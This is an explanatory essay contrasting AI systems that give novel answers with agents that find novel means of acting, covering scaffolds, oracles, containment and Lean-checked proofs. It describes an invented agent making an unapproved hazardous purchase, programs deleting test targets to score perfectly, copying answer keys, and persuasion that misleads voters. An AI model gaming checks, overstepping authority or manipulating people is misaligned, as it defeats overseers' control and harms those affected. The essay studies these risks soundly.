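# Novel answers versus novel means of acting in the world

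## Background: systems that answer and systems that act

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can surprise its overseers in two ways. It can produce a novel answer, meaning an output such as a proof, design, hypothesis or forecast whose content they did not anticipate. It can also use a novel means, which is a way of bringing about a result in the world that they did not anticipate. The difference matters for safety mostly because people can examine an answer before they use it, whereas an unforeseen action may take effect before anyone examines it.

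In an invented example, a chemical company asks two AI systems, one that answers and one that acts, for a cheaper alternative to the platinum catalyst in its reactor. A catalyst speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. The first system can read the company's reaction data and show its answer on a screen. After some hours it displays a formula for a compound of iron and nickel with a little tin, in a structure that no chemist on the staff would have tried. The chemists can debate the formula, make a gram of the compound in a fume hood, or discard the idea.

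The second system has the same data, plus a budget of $50,000, an email account and a purchasing account. The staff expect it to research alternatives and order samples from the usual suppliers. Instead it finds a bankrupt refinery auctioning off half-used platinum catalyst, registers the company as a bidder, wins a lot for $9,000 and books a truck. No instruction forbids any of this, because nobody had thought of it. The catalyst is cheap, it works, and it is chemically the same material the company was already buying. But by the time a manager hears of the purchase, the company owns half a tonne of material that the local regulator may well class as hazardous waste.

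### Models, searches and selection criteria

Each system is built around a model, a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models as usually made of layers of simple processing units, with a number called a weight setting the strength of each connection between them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its outputs score better on an objective the developers chose. A language model is a model of this kind that, on its own, only takes in text and produces text one fragment at a time.

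Finding a good formula also takes a search, a procedure that generates candidates and keeps the better ones. Every search needs a selection criterion, a rule for preferring one candidate to another. For the catalyst, the rule might be the lowest cost per kilogram among materials that keep the reaction above a certain speed. Planning is a search too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on the dangers of AI systems that act, describes a plan as the result of searching for the sequence of actions most likely to succeed. It adds that the search need not find the best plan, since several will usually be good enough. The search can be explicit, as when a chess program works through a tree of possible moves before picking one, or it can happen largely in training, as with a neural network that then proposes a move at once.

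In the catalyst case, the range of candidates matters more than the rule. The first system searches over formulas, while the second searches over possible actions, so under the rule "cheapest catalyst that works" it can consider buying from a bankruptcy auction. The rule ranks that purchase by price alone unless someone has written waste regulations into it.

### How a model that writes text comes to act

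A system's environment is everything outside it that its actions can change, including computers, instruments, people and institutions. A language model interacts with its environment through a scaffold, which is ordinary software that feeds the model inputs, calls tools for it and acts on its outputs. A tool is any software that the scaffold can run for the model, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service.

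Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, a note about folders and permissions, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments. If the model produces a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, potentially hundreds of times, until the model produces a message with no tool call. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model first outputs a command to print that file, the scaffold runs the command, and the file's contents go into the next prompt.

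A system can go from answering to acting without any change inside the model. "Bid $9,000 on lot 14" is advice when a chemist reads it on a screen, but it becomes an actual bid if the scaffold passes it to the auction site. Bolin notes that a coding agent's output is not limited to its message, because its tool calls can modify the user's machine, and that the main output is often the code it wrote or edited. The agent's closing message describes work that is already on the disk.

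It follows that the power to act belongs to an arrangement and not to a model alone. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of the research on agents up to August 2026, write the arrangement as

S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H the harness (their word for the scaffold), E the environment, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. A change in any one of the four can change what happens. A model can reason well and have no authority to act, they point out, and a weak model can hold broad credentials. They also cite work on SWE-agent, a coding system, as evidence that a redesigned set of commands and feedback can alter what a model accomplishes while its weights stay the same.

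The setup also includes limits on action, which can have gaps. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine. According to Bolin, that sandbox does not cover tools from other suppliers, which must enforce their own limits. Two people running the same model may therefore give it access to quite different environments, perhaps without realising it.

### Oracles, tools and agents

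Writers on AI safety had names for these arrangements well before language models could operate a browser. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) describe an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The exception matters because an answer can affect the world through what its readers do. The three authors thought that even this narrow kind of system posed considerable challenges, and they reviewed various methods for controlling one.

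In the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an alternative, which he called a tool and considered importantly different. His main example in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity concerned with advanced AI, was Google Maps. The software compares several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change a setting.

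Karnofsky reduced the contrast between tools and agents to two programs, each with two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, its probable intermediate outcomes, and which other actions score well. The agent instead executes A. If more data would improve the tool's results, it can display a recommendation to collect some.

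Karnofsky's objection to oracles concerned their internal workings. The oracles he had seen discussed were agents in a box, each with its own goal that its keepers had to contain or design with great care. A tool, as he conceived it, has no overarching goal. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but there is no reason to expect it to trick its users. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists among the problems with oracles that their responses might manipulate users into asking easy, useless questions. One would expect this if the selection criterion rewarded only a high rate of correct answers. In the broad sense, any system built only to answer questions is an oracle, and Karnofsky's tool is an oracle with no goal behind its answers.

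An agent is now usually understood as a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, adjusting them to what it observes. (Karnofsky used "tool" for a whole system that leaves the acting to people, whereas the tools in a tool call are what allow a model to act.) Karnofsky's two-step agent lacks this adjustment. He argued that programmers could separate calculation from execution in practically all the software of the day, and this is plainly true of a route planner. The separation is harder to find in a loop like the one in Codex, because the tenth action depends on the result of the ninth, so there may be no moment when the complete action A exists for somebody to read. A person can still approve each call, but that could mean judging two hundred small steps one at a time instead of reading a single plan.

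### Agency as a matter of degree

Many real systems fall between the route planner and the free-roaming buyer. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) break agency into three components, each a matter of degree. They work at LawZero, which is trying to build a predictor with no preferences about how events turn out, and they needed to specify what such a predictor should lack.

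Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only show a number, while a chess robot can move the pieces. A language model connected to the internet can write to people, look things up in databases and run programs. The first catalyst system has almost no affordances beyond its screen, while the second can do whatever an email account and $50,000 make possible.

Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, since it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, lacks it if training only fits the model's probabilities to observations, but acquires a preference if someone artificially doubles the weight on one category. Fornasiere and colleagues think that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor,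 but that developers can easily make it so by training it further, or merely by placing it in a scaffold that sets it a goal.

Intelligence, the last component, covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows. A system is agentic to the extent that it has high levels of all three components, and Fornasiere and colleagues start from the idea that removing any one of them cuts the risk substantially. An intelligent system with strong preferences cannot affect anything if it has no affordances, and a system without preferences has no reason to use even vast affordances in any particular direction.

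The account is useful, but it makes the components sound easier to remove than they are. Affordances are hard to reduce to zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a system confined to a sandbox can still affect the world through the people who read its output. It also observes that restricting a system to the internet doesn't limit it much, since the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

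Goal-directedness can also come from outside the question-answering system. The paper describes a user who repeatedly asks such a system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, has a scaffold execute each answer, and feeds the resulting observations back in. Each reply is still only an answer. The paper holds that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state that keeps track of the goal from one step to the next. Here the scaffold can supply that state, much as the ever-longer prompt does in Codex.

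### Two questions

Most of the value that people hope to get from AI may require only novel answers. A mathematical proof just needs a person or a computer to check it. A catalyst formula isn't useful until someone has made and tested the catalyst, but chemists can do that themselves or hand it to an autonomous laboratory, where software chooses the experiments and machines run them. If answers do provide most of the value, people could do without systems that find their own ways of acting in the world, and might lose mainly speed and convenience.

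It is also unclear whether anyone can keep novel answers separate from novel ways of acting once systems carry out their own plans. The company would probably like its second system to be inventive in chemistry and conventional in procurement. But a search good enough to find an unusual formula may also find an unusual way to buy supplies, such as a strange auction.

Safety depends on both questions because of when the checking happens. The chemists can test a gram of the iron-nickel compound before they put a tonne of it in the reactor. The compound might still give off a toxic by-product that none of their tests look for, but they decide when to take that risk and on what scale. In the auction, the review begins after the company has signed a contract. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that agents differ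 from earlier generative models because their actions directly change their surroundings, including any other systems linked to them. Fornasiere and colleagues add that autonomous cars and coding agents already cause harm through mistakes that happen faster than they can be checked.

Zhu and Cai grade delegated authority from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct changes in the environment. Requiring approval is a middle course that keeps much of what makes answers safer, because a proposed action is only text until somebody agrees to it. But approval takes time, and a rule about which actions need it covers only the kinds of action its writers anticipated. If the company had required a signature on every purchase above $10,000, the $9,000 bid would not have needed one.

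## How to tell a novel answer from a novel means

The two catalyst systems are easy to tell apart because they differ in three respects. One compared formulas and found an iron-nickel formula that was new in its content, leaving chemists to do whatever came next. The other searched over actions and made a purchase itself, through an auction that was new in its causal route, the chain of events by which the company came to own some catalyst. Many cases are less clear, so it helps to ask separately what is new, who carries it out, and what criterion was used to select it.

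Whether to call something a novel answer or a novel means depends on what is new about it. Who carries it out affects whether people can examine it first. The criterion used to rank candidates is the best guide to future surprises, because a search that ranks them by results will keep favouring whatever produces results, including methods nobody has thought to forbid.

What counts as unforeseen depends on what the people overseeing the system expected beforehand. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) warn that people tend to overestimate afterwards how predictable an event was. Their paper, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collects anecdotes about programs that evolve through copying, mutation and selection.

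### Selecting by content and selecting by effects

Let q be a question, a a candidate answer and C a score. A system that selects by content outputs

a* = argmax_a C(q, a),

which means the candidate with the highest score for that question. For a proof, C might be 1 if every step follows from earlier ones and 0 otherwise. For the catalyst, C might combine predicted cost with reaction speed. Computing such a score takes a good deal of chemistry, so selecting by content doesn't require ignorance of the world. It only requires that the score stay the same whatever happens after somebody reads the answer.

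A system that selects by effects uses

π* = argmax_π E[U(outcome) | the system follows π].

Here π is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. U is the utility, a number for how good an outcome is, and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cosmology, formulates scientific discovery this way. Its policy picks each action based on the goal, the available tools and the context so far, and the best policy has the highest expected utility over the whole run of actions and observations. U could be as harmless as a measure of how well a theory fits telescope data. But the formula ranks policies by their outcomes, so a policy that borrows somebody else's computer without asking will score well if it leads to a better fit and U doesn't penalize the borrowing.

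An outside observer can test for this kind of selection. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions came to have different effects. Its smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right but slips on ice and goes the other way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for going left. If somebody lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will switch to going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also has a reliable effect on the world, but it is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change size if the pipe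 were wider.

The same test works on answers. Suppose that displaying the iron-nickel formula would cause the head of chemistry to resign. A system that selects answers by their content would display it anyway, and would do the same if the result were a promotion. If the output changes when only its effects change, the system is selecting at least partly by effects.

They can do so even when the system only answers questions. In this mixed case it outputs

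a* = argmax_a E[U(outcome) | people receive a].

A system can output only answers and still rank them by their effects on the people who receive them. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky's critique, shows how this could happen in a tool that lists plans for people to choose from. The tool needs a criterion for summarising its plans well. If the criterion is that people in the future would agree the summary was good, the top plan might be to rewire their minds so that they agree. Armstrong assumes a superintelligent system, but a help desk that keeps whichever replies earn the highest customer ratings already selects answers by their effects, and flattery may well be rated higher than an accurate account of the refund policy. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions a further possibility, that changing the world could make questions about it easier to answer.

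The formulas also clarify how Karnofsky's tool differed from his agent. Both programs calculate which action would maximise P, but they differ in who carries it out. A plan on a screen is therefore an odd sort of answer, because its score depends on what would happen if somebody followed it, but not on what happens because somebody sees it. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that this limit disappears once P includes how the operators would respond to seeing the plan.

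The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew a related distinction between theoretical reasoning, which aims at truth, and practical reasoning, which leads to action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret* (1998) recounts her example of a shopper with a list and a detective who follows, listing what goes into the basket. The two lists may match word for word, but if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small, 2022) discusses a later passage in which Anscombe wrote that the premises and their logical relations are the same in both kinds of reasoning, and that the main difference is what people use them for. So the wording of an output may not show whether it is an answer or a means. For example, "Lot 14 is half-used platinum and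 bidding is slow" could be a line in a market report or the reason for a bid.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in a match in Seoul. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so strange that Lee, who had thought the program was merely a machine, decided it was creative. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's account of the project, puts the chance of anyone using the move at 1 in 10,000. According to Google Arts & Culture, that figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations of what a player would choose.

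The move is a means because of the criterion AlphaGo used to select it. The technical paper on AlphaGo (Silver, 2016) describes a network that first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Self-play then trained it to win games rather than to predict moves accurately, and a second network learned to predict the winner from a given position. A program that only imitated experts would hardly ever play a move with a 1 in 10,000 predicted chance of being played by an expert. AlphaGo played the move because of its likely effect on the outcome of the game.

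Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead programmers, sat across from Lee and placed the program's stones as shown on a monitor, as RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo beat a Go world champion* recounts. Having a person place the stone did not turn the move into advice, because Huang's job was to place it whatever he thought of the move, so he added no check on the program.

Move 37 was therefore a novel means, but only within the game of Go. Every action AlphaGo compared was a legal move, and every outcome was a win or a loss. If the rules had rewarded the player with less territory, training would have produced different play. Any effect the move had outside the game, such as on Lee's health, would not have changed its score. With respect to the world outside the game, the move was like an answer, and a Go textbook could print it as the solution to a problem. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology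 and beyond*, treats the move as a sign that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. They may have been, but unlike a game of Go, a laboratory has no rule book that limits what can happen in it.

A much less famous move won by a means outside the game. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class tournament at the University of Texas at Austin in which students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many matches by immediately playing a move an enormous distance away. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. As in Go, the move was legal and the criterion was winning. Both moves can be written as coordinates, but AlphaGo's worked through the position on the board, while the tic-tac-toe move worked through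 the computers' memory, which nobody had thought of as part of the game.

### Programs, essays and protocols

A computer program is a text, and a search can select it without running it. If a reviewer reads a sorting routine and finds it correct and surprisingly short, the routine is a novel answer. But people usually score a program by running it, and a running program can act on its environment.

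Lehman and colleagues give examples from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. In one evaluation, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. The tests were badly specified and the repair was bad, but only the program's output was unusual. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the target output stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files when it ran. With nothing to compare against, the test function gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

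The deletion is a novel means because a change in the environment raised the score. The experimenters presumably thought of their score as C(q, a), a comparison between an output and a target, but they had built a measurement, and the candidates could tamper with the thing it measured. Any score obtained by running a program can fail in this way unless something prevents the program from reaching the scoring equipment.

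An essay changes its environment only through its readers. Suppose a city council asks an AI system for the best case for a new tram line. The system could rank drafts by the accuracy of their figures and the strength of their argument, or by how many residents each would persuade to vote yes. Both rankings might pick the same draft, which would be a novel answer if the council had not expected its argument. Under the second ranking it would also be a mixed case, and the difference would probably show over many such requests. The system might start to choose drafts that leave out awkward costs, or that suggest to opponents that the vote is on Thursday when it is on Tuesday. Misleading opponents about the date is a novel means of winning a referendum, even though the system only wrote text.

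Whether an experimental protocol is a novel answer or a novel means depends mostly on whether anyone reads it before it is run. A protocol is a list of steps, such as dissolving a salt, heating it to 80 degrees and adding acid drop by drop, and a system would normally select it for what the experiment is likely to reveal. An unfamiliar protocol on paper is a novel answer. Chemists who read it before they start know what steps they will perform, although they may not foresee the gas that comes off at step six. If an autonomous laboratory devises the same protocol and runs it before anyone has read it, the laboratory is using a novel means.

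### The answer key and the evolved radio

An AI system can also reach an expected answer by unexpected means. Suppose an examiner gives a system a hundred calculus problems and a computer to work on, but forgets to lock the folder that contains the answer key. The system opens the folder and copies the answers. The examiner wrote those answers, so only the system's method is new to them, which is the reverse of the iron-nickel formula.

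Marking each answer with C(q, a) will not reveal the copying, since a correct answer gets full marks wherever it came from. What matters is the range of things the system compared. A search over possible values for an integral cannot copy from a folder. A search over sequences of computer commands can, and if the only criterion is the final mark, it has every reason to. (Current models do sometimes cheat on tests in much this way.)

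A well-known circuit from 2002 took an unforeseen route without any model or plan at all. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally set that rate with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted to do without one and supplied only ten transistors. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best existing ones, chose how a board of electronic switches would connect the transistors. It tried each arrangement in real hardware and scored it by

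fitness = A + k (f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|)

if the average frequency f was above 60 Hz, and by A alone otherwise. A is the strength of the output, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency samples, so a steady signal scored better than an erratic one. The target frequency was 25,000 Hz. The 60 Hz threshold was there to exclude the hum of the British mains supply, which is 50 Hz. Layzell had also found that evolution got nowhere unless the score rewarded a strong output even when it was just noise, because transistors are very unlikely to start oscillating by chance.

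Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well even though an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. They had apparently amplified radio waves from nearby PCs, which were steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling to pass for stable oscillation. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

The winning switch settings are a wrong answer to the question of how to build an oscillator, though one could call them a novel one. In a room without PCs, the circuit would presumably produce little of interest. The circuit is a novel means because it got a good reading to the measuring equipment by a new route. The algorithm selected this circuit by its effects too, although it measured them by trial and didn't have to predict anything.

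Calling this a means may seem to credit ten transistors with a purpose. Kenton and colleagues address a similar worry about thermostats. If somebody changes a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will not adapt, so by their definition it is not an agent. But designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Similarly, the finished radio could not adapt to a room without PCs, but the evolutionary process could have, by breeding a different circuit. The same is true of a trained model whose weights no longer change, so the question about the criterion has to cover training as well as the finished system.

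### How far a narrow domain limits surprise

AlphaGo's surprising moves were all moves on the board, while Layzell's circuit made use of things elsewhere in the laboratory. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) helps to explain the difference. It defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable in a domain, relative to us, when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the chessboard but easily containable in the wider world, since the novice knows it won't reach out and knock over the board.

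The classic reason for uncontainability is superior intelligence. Anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue. But Yudkowsky notes that a less capable system can be just as unpredictable if it searches in places that people find difficult, and he thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms are of this kind. The radio is an example, since the genetic algorithm was no better at electrical engineering than Layzell.

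A sufficiently narrow domain leaves even a superior player no novel way to win, as long as the player stays inside it. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only while the player can't use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent. The scenario is deliberately absurd, but every game and every computer is embedded in the real world, which is not a narrow domain. *Rich domain*, a short note, orders domains by richness, from tic-tac-toe as pure logic to the whole world, and ranks tic-tac-toe on a real table above Go as pure logic. *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, lists some ways to win a real game of chess, including bribing the referees and switching pieces when the opponent isn't looking.

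Bird and Layzell found physical examples of this. In earlier experiments, some circuits had used the oscilloscope as part of their wiring and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Some of the true oscillators worked until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell concluded that this kind of evolution may exploit any physical characteristic that can influence the circuit.

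A good reply to all this is that a connection to the rest of the world is not necessarily a usable option. Arbital's notes concede that a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the moon, but that no AI could plausibly control anything that way. *Strong uncontainability* asks whether the options left to a well-isolated oracle might be "too small and flat" to include anything interesting. It also notes that known laws limit any agent, however intelligent. Nobody will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, for example. Simulations are a more practical way to limit the options because, as Bird and Layzell point out, the programmer has to specify in advance how things in them can interact. Simulated creatures do exploit bugs. Lehman and colleagues describe some that launched themselves into the air by knocking two of their own body parts together, but these creatures remained inside the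 simulation.

The reply seems right about AlphaGo, which was trained only on Go and could output only a pass or one of at most 361 points on the board each turn. The reply is harder to apply in general, because someone has to establish what a given system can reach, and the obvious list may be incomplete. For example, the soldering iron mattered in Layzell's laboratory despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering on the mains.

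A more intelligent system might also get results in ways that people would not understand in advance. Yudkowsky calls this strong uncontainability, and compares it to showing the sketch of an air conditioner to someone from the 11th century, who would lack the facts needed to see why it would cool a house. That person could still test the machine in an empty barn, provided it was only a proposed answer and was not already installed. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence in containing a superintelligent system, in a sandbox without any rich output channel, is nearer 20% or 80%. A system with a web browser and a purchasing account already has a rich output channel, so the argument that it can be contained because it has few options hardly applies.

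The hard cases sort as follows.

| Case | What is new | Who carries it out | What selected it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Route to a win on the board | Huang, on AlphaGo's instructions | Predicted chance of winning | Novel means, confined to the game |
| Distant tic-tac-toe move | Route to a win through rivals' memory | The evolved player | Success in play | Novel means |
| Sorting routine under review | Content of the code | Nobody yet | Correctness and length | Novel answer |
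| Program that deletes target files | Route to a perfect score | The computer running it | Score after running | Novel means |
| Persuasive essay | Content, or route to votes | Readers | Quality of argument, or predicted votes | Novel answer if judged on quality; mixed if judged on votes |
| Experimental protocol | The steps | Chemists or an autonomous laboratory | Expected value of the results | Novel answer on paper; novel means if run unread |
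| Answer copied from a key | Route to the answer | The system | Final mark | Novel means, familiar answer |
| Evolved radio | Source of the signal | The circuit | Measured output | Novel means |

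## Machine-checked proof: novelty confined to the answer

A formal proof is the closest thing to a pure answer that an AI system can produce. Its score C(q, a) depends only on a statement q and a proof a, and a computer can calculate it without anyone acting on the proof. In 2026, AI systems found proofs of several famous conjectures, and computers confirmed the best known of them before any person fully understood it.

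### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. In practice, this takes a computer because there are so many steps to check. Programs that do this are called proof assistants. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which is also a programming language and was introduced by Leonardo de Moura in 2013. Its users share a library, Mathlib, of nearly 300,000 theorems that anyone can cite instead of proving again.

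Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

`theorem square : ∃ n : Nat, n * n = 1849 := ⟨43, rfl⟩`

The part between the first colon and the := is the statement that there exists a natural number n whose square is 1849. The expression after the := is the proof term, which serves as the proof. It pairs the number 43 with rfl, which stands for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself.

A small program called the kernel checks the term against the statement. To prove that some number has a property, a term must supply a number and a proof that this number has it. The kernel therefore puts 43 in place of n, which leaves rfl to prove that 43 × 43 = 1849. It multiplies, gets 1849 on both sides and accepts the theorem. If the pair began with 42, the two sides would be 1764 and 1849, and the kernel would reject the pair.

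Another command, `#print axioms`, lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that a theorem depends on. This theorem depends on none. Most serious mathematics in Lean uses at least one of three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another is the axiom of choice, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal after grouping them together.

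The kernel does the same multiplication whether someone found the number 43 by taking a square root, trying every number from 1 upward, or copying the answer from a stolen exam paper. The same holds for longer proofs. People seldom write a long proof term by hand. They write shorter instructions, which the elaborator, a part of Lean much larger than the kernel, expands into a term. De Moura calls the elaborator "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). It can be full of mistakes, and so can a language model that writes its input, because the kernel checks the resulting term.

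Langley (2026) concludes in *We have proof automation now* that once a statement is correct, it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains. He allows two exceptions: engineers have to repair proofs when the code they describe changes, and a complicated enough proof can exhaust the checker's memory.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers. Its zeros, the points where it equals zero, govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Some of these zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the others have real part ½.

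Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, after months of work with the company's model Claude. Alpöge had noticed two very different ideas working together in a toy problem, and he steered Claude toward a version of the real problem that resembled the toy one. Claude did much of the rest. The argument needed a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians.

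The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), which nobody was going to referee. The Lean and Mathlib communities still certified the proof as correct the next day (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

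They could do this because only one task, reading the statement, needs judgment, and the rest are mechanical. Number theorists had already vetted Mathlib's version of the statement. Volunteers put that version in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the proof files and got the same export, a raw record of the whole proof. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then went through it.

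In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that the export unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. A checker called nanoda verified it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a newer one, con-leche, took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, which rules out a doctored library. The theorems depended only on the three standard axioms.

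On November 25 Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five theorems. These are the Riemann hypothesis and four related statements, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein, who had already checked the long version, reported a day later that six kernels had accepted the short one after five hours (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

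### Three results with other kinds of checking

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that a grid gives many such pairs, and conjectured that no other arrangement gives many more. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The proof used algebraic number theory, which researchers on the problem would not normally have turned to. It was written in ordinary mathematical prose, so people had to check it. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians did.

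*OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026) reports that even a shortened version of the model's reasoning ran to more than 75,000 words. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, attributed the success to persistence with directions that a person would have judged not worth more time. Searches often surprise people in this way, and here this persistence affected only the content of the proof.

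By July 2026, somebody using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. One can check a counterexample directly by calculating the determinant and finding, for example, two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

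Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have also gone through it and understood it. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof in early November, on the third day of a run with a non-public Anthropic model.

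### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement is the intended one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to misstate in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

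A true statement that is weaker than the intended theorem is a more dangerous mistake than a false one, because Lean can accept a proof of it, whereas nobody will be able to prove the false one. OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, and 290 of them came with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code might have assumed that it did.

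Definitions can hide the same problem. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny files that all compile. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls the number 1 prime. Three of the fakes change definitions or types. They pass every kernel because what they prove is true under the altered meanings, so only someone who reads the definitions will notice.

For some theorems that is a lot of reading. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A proof is evidence against a definition that describes one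 of the groups wrongly, because the real group would then be missing from the list and the theorem would presumably be false. But a definition that accidentally admitted too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is not evidence against that kind of error.

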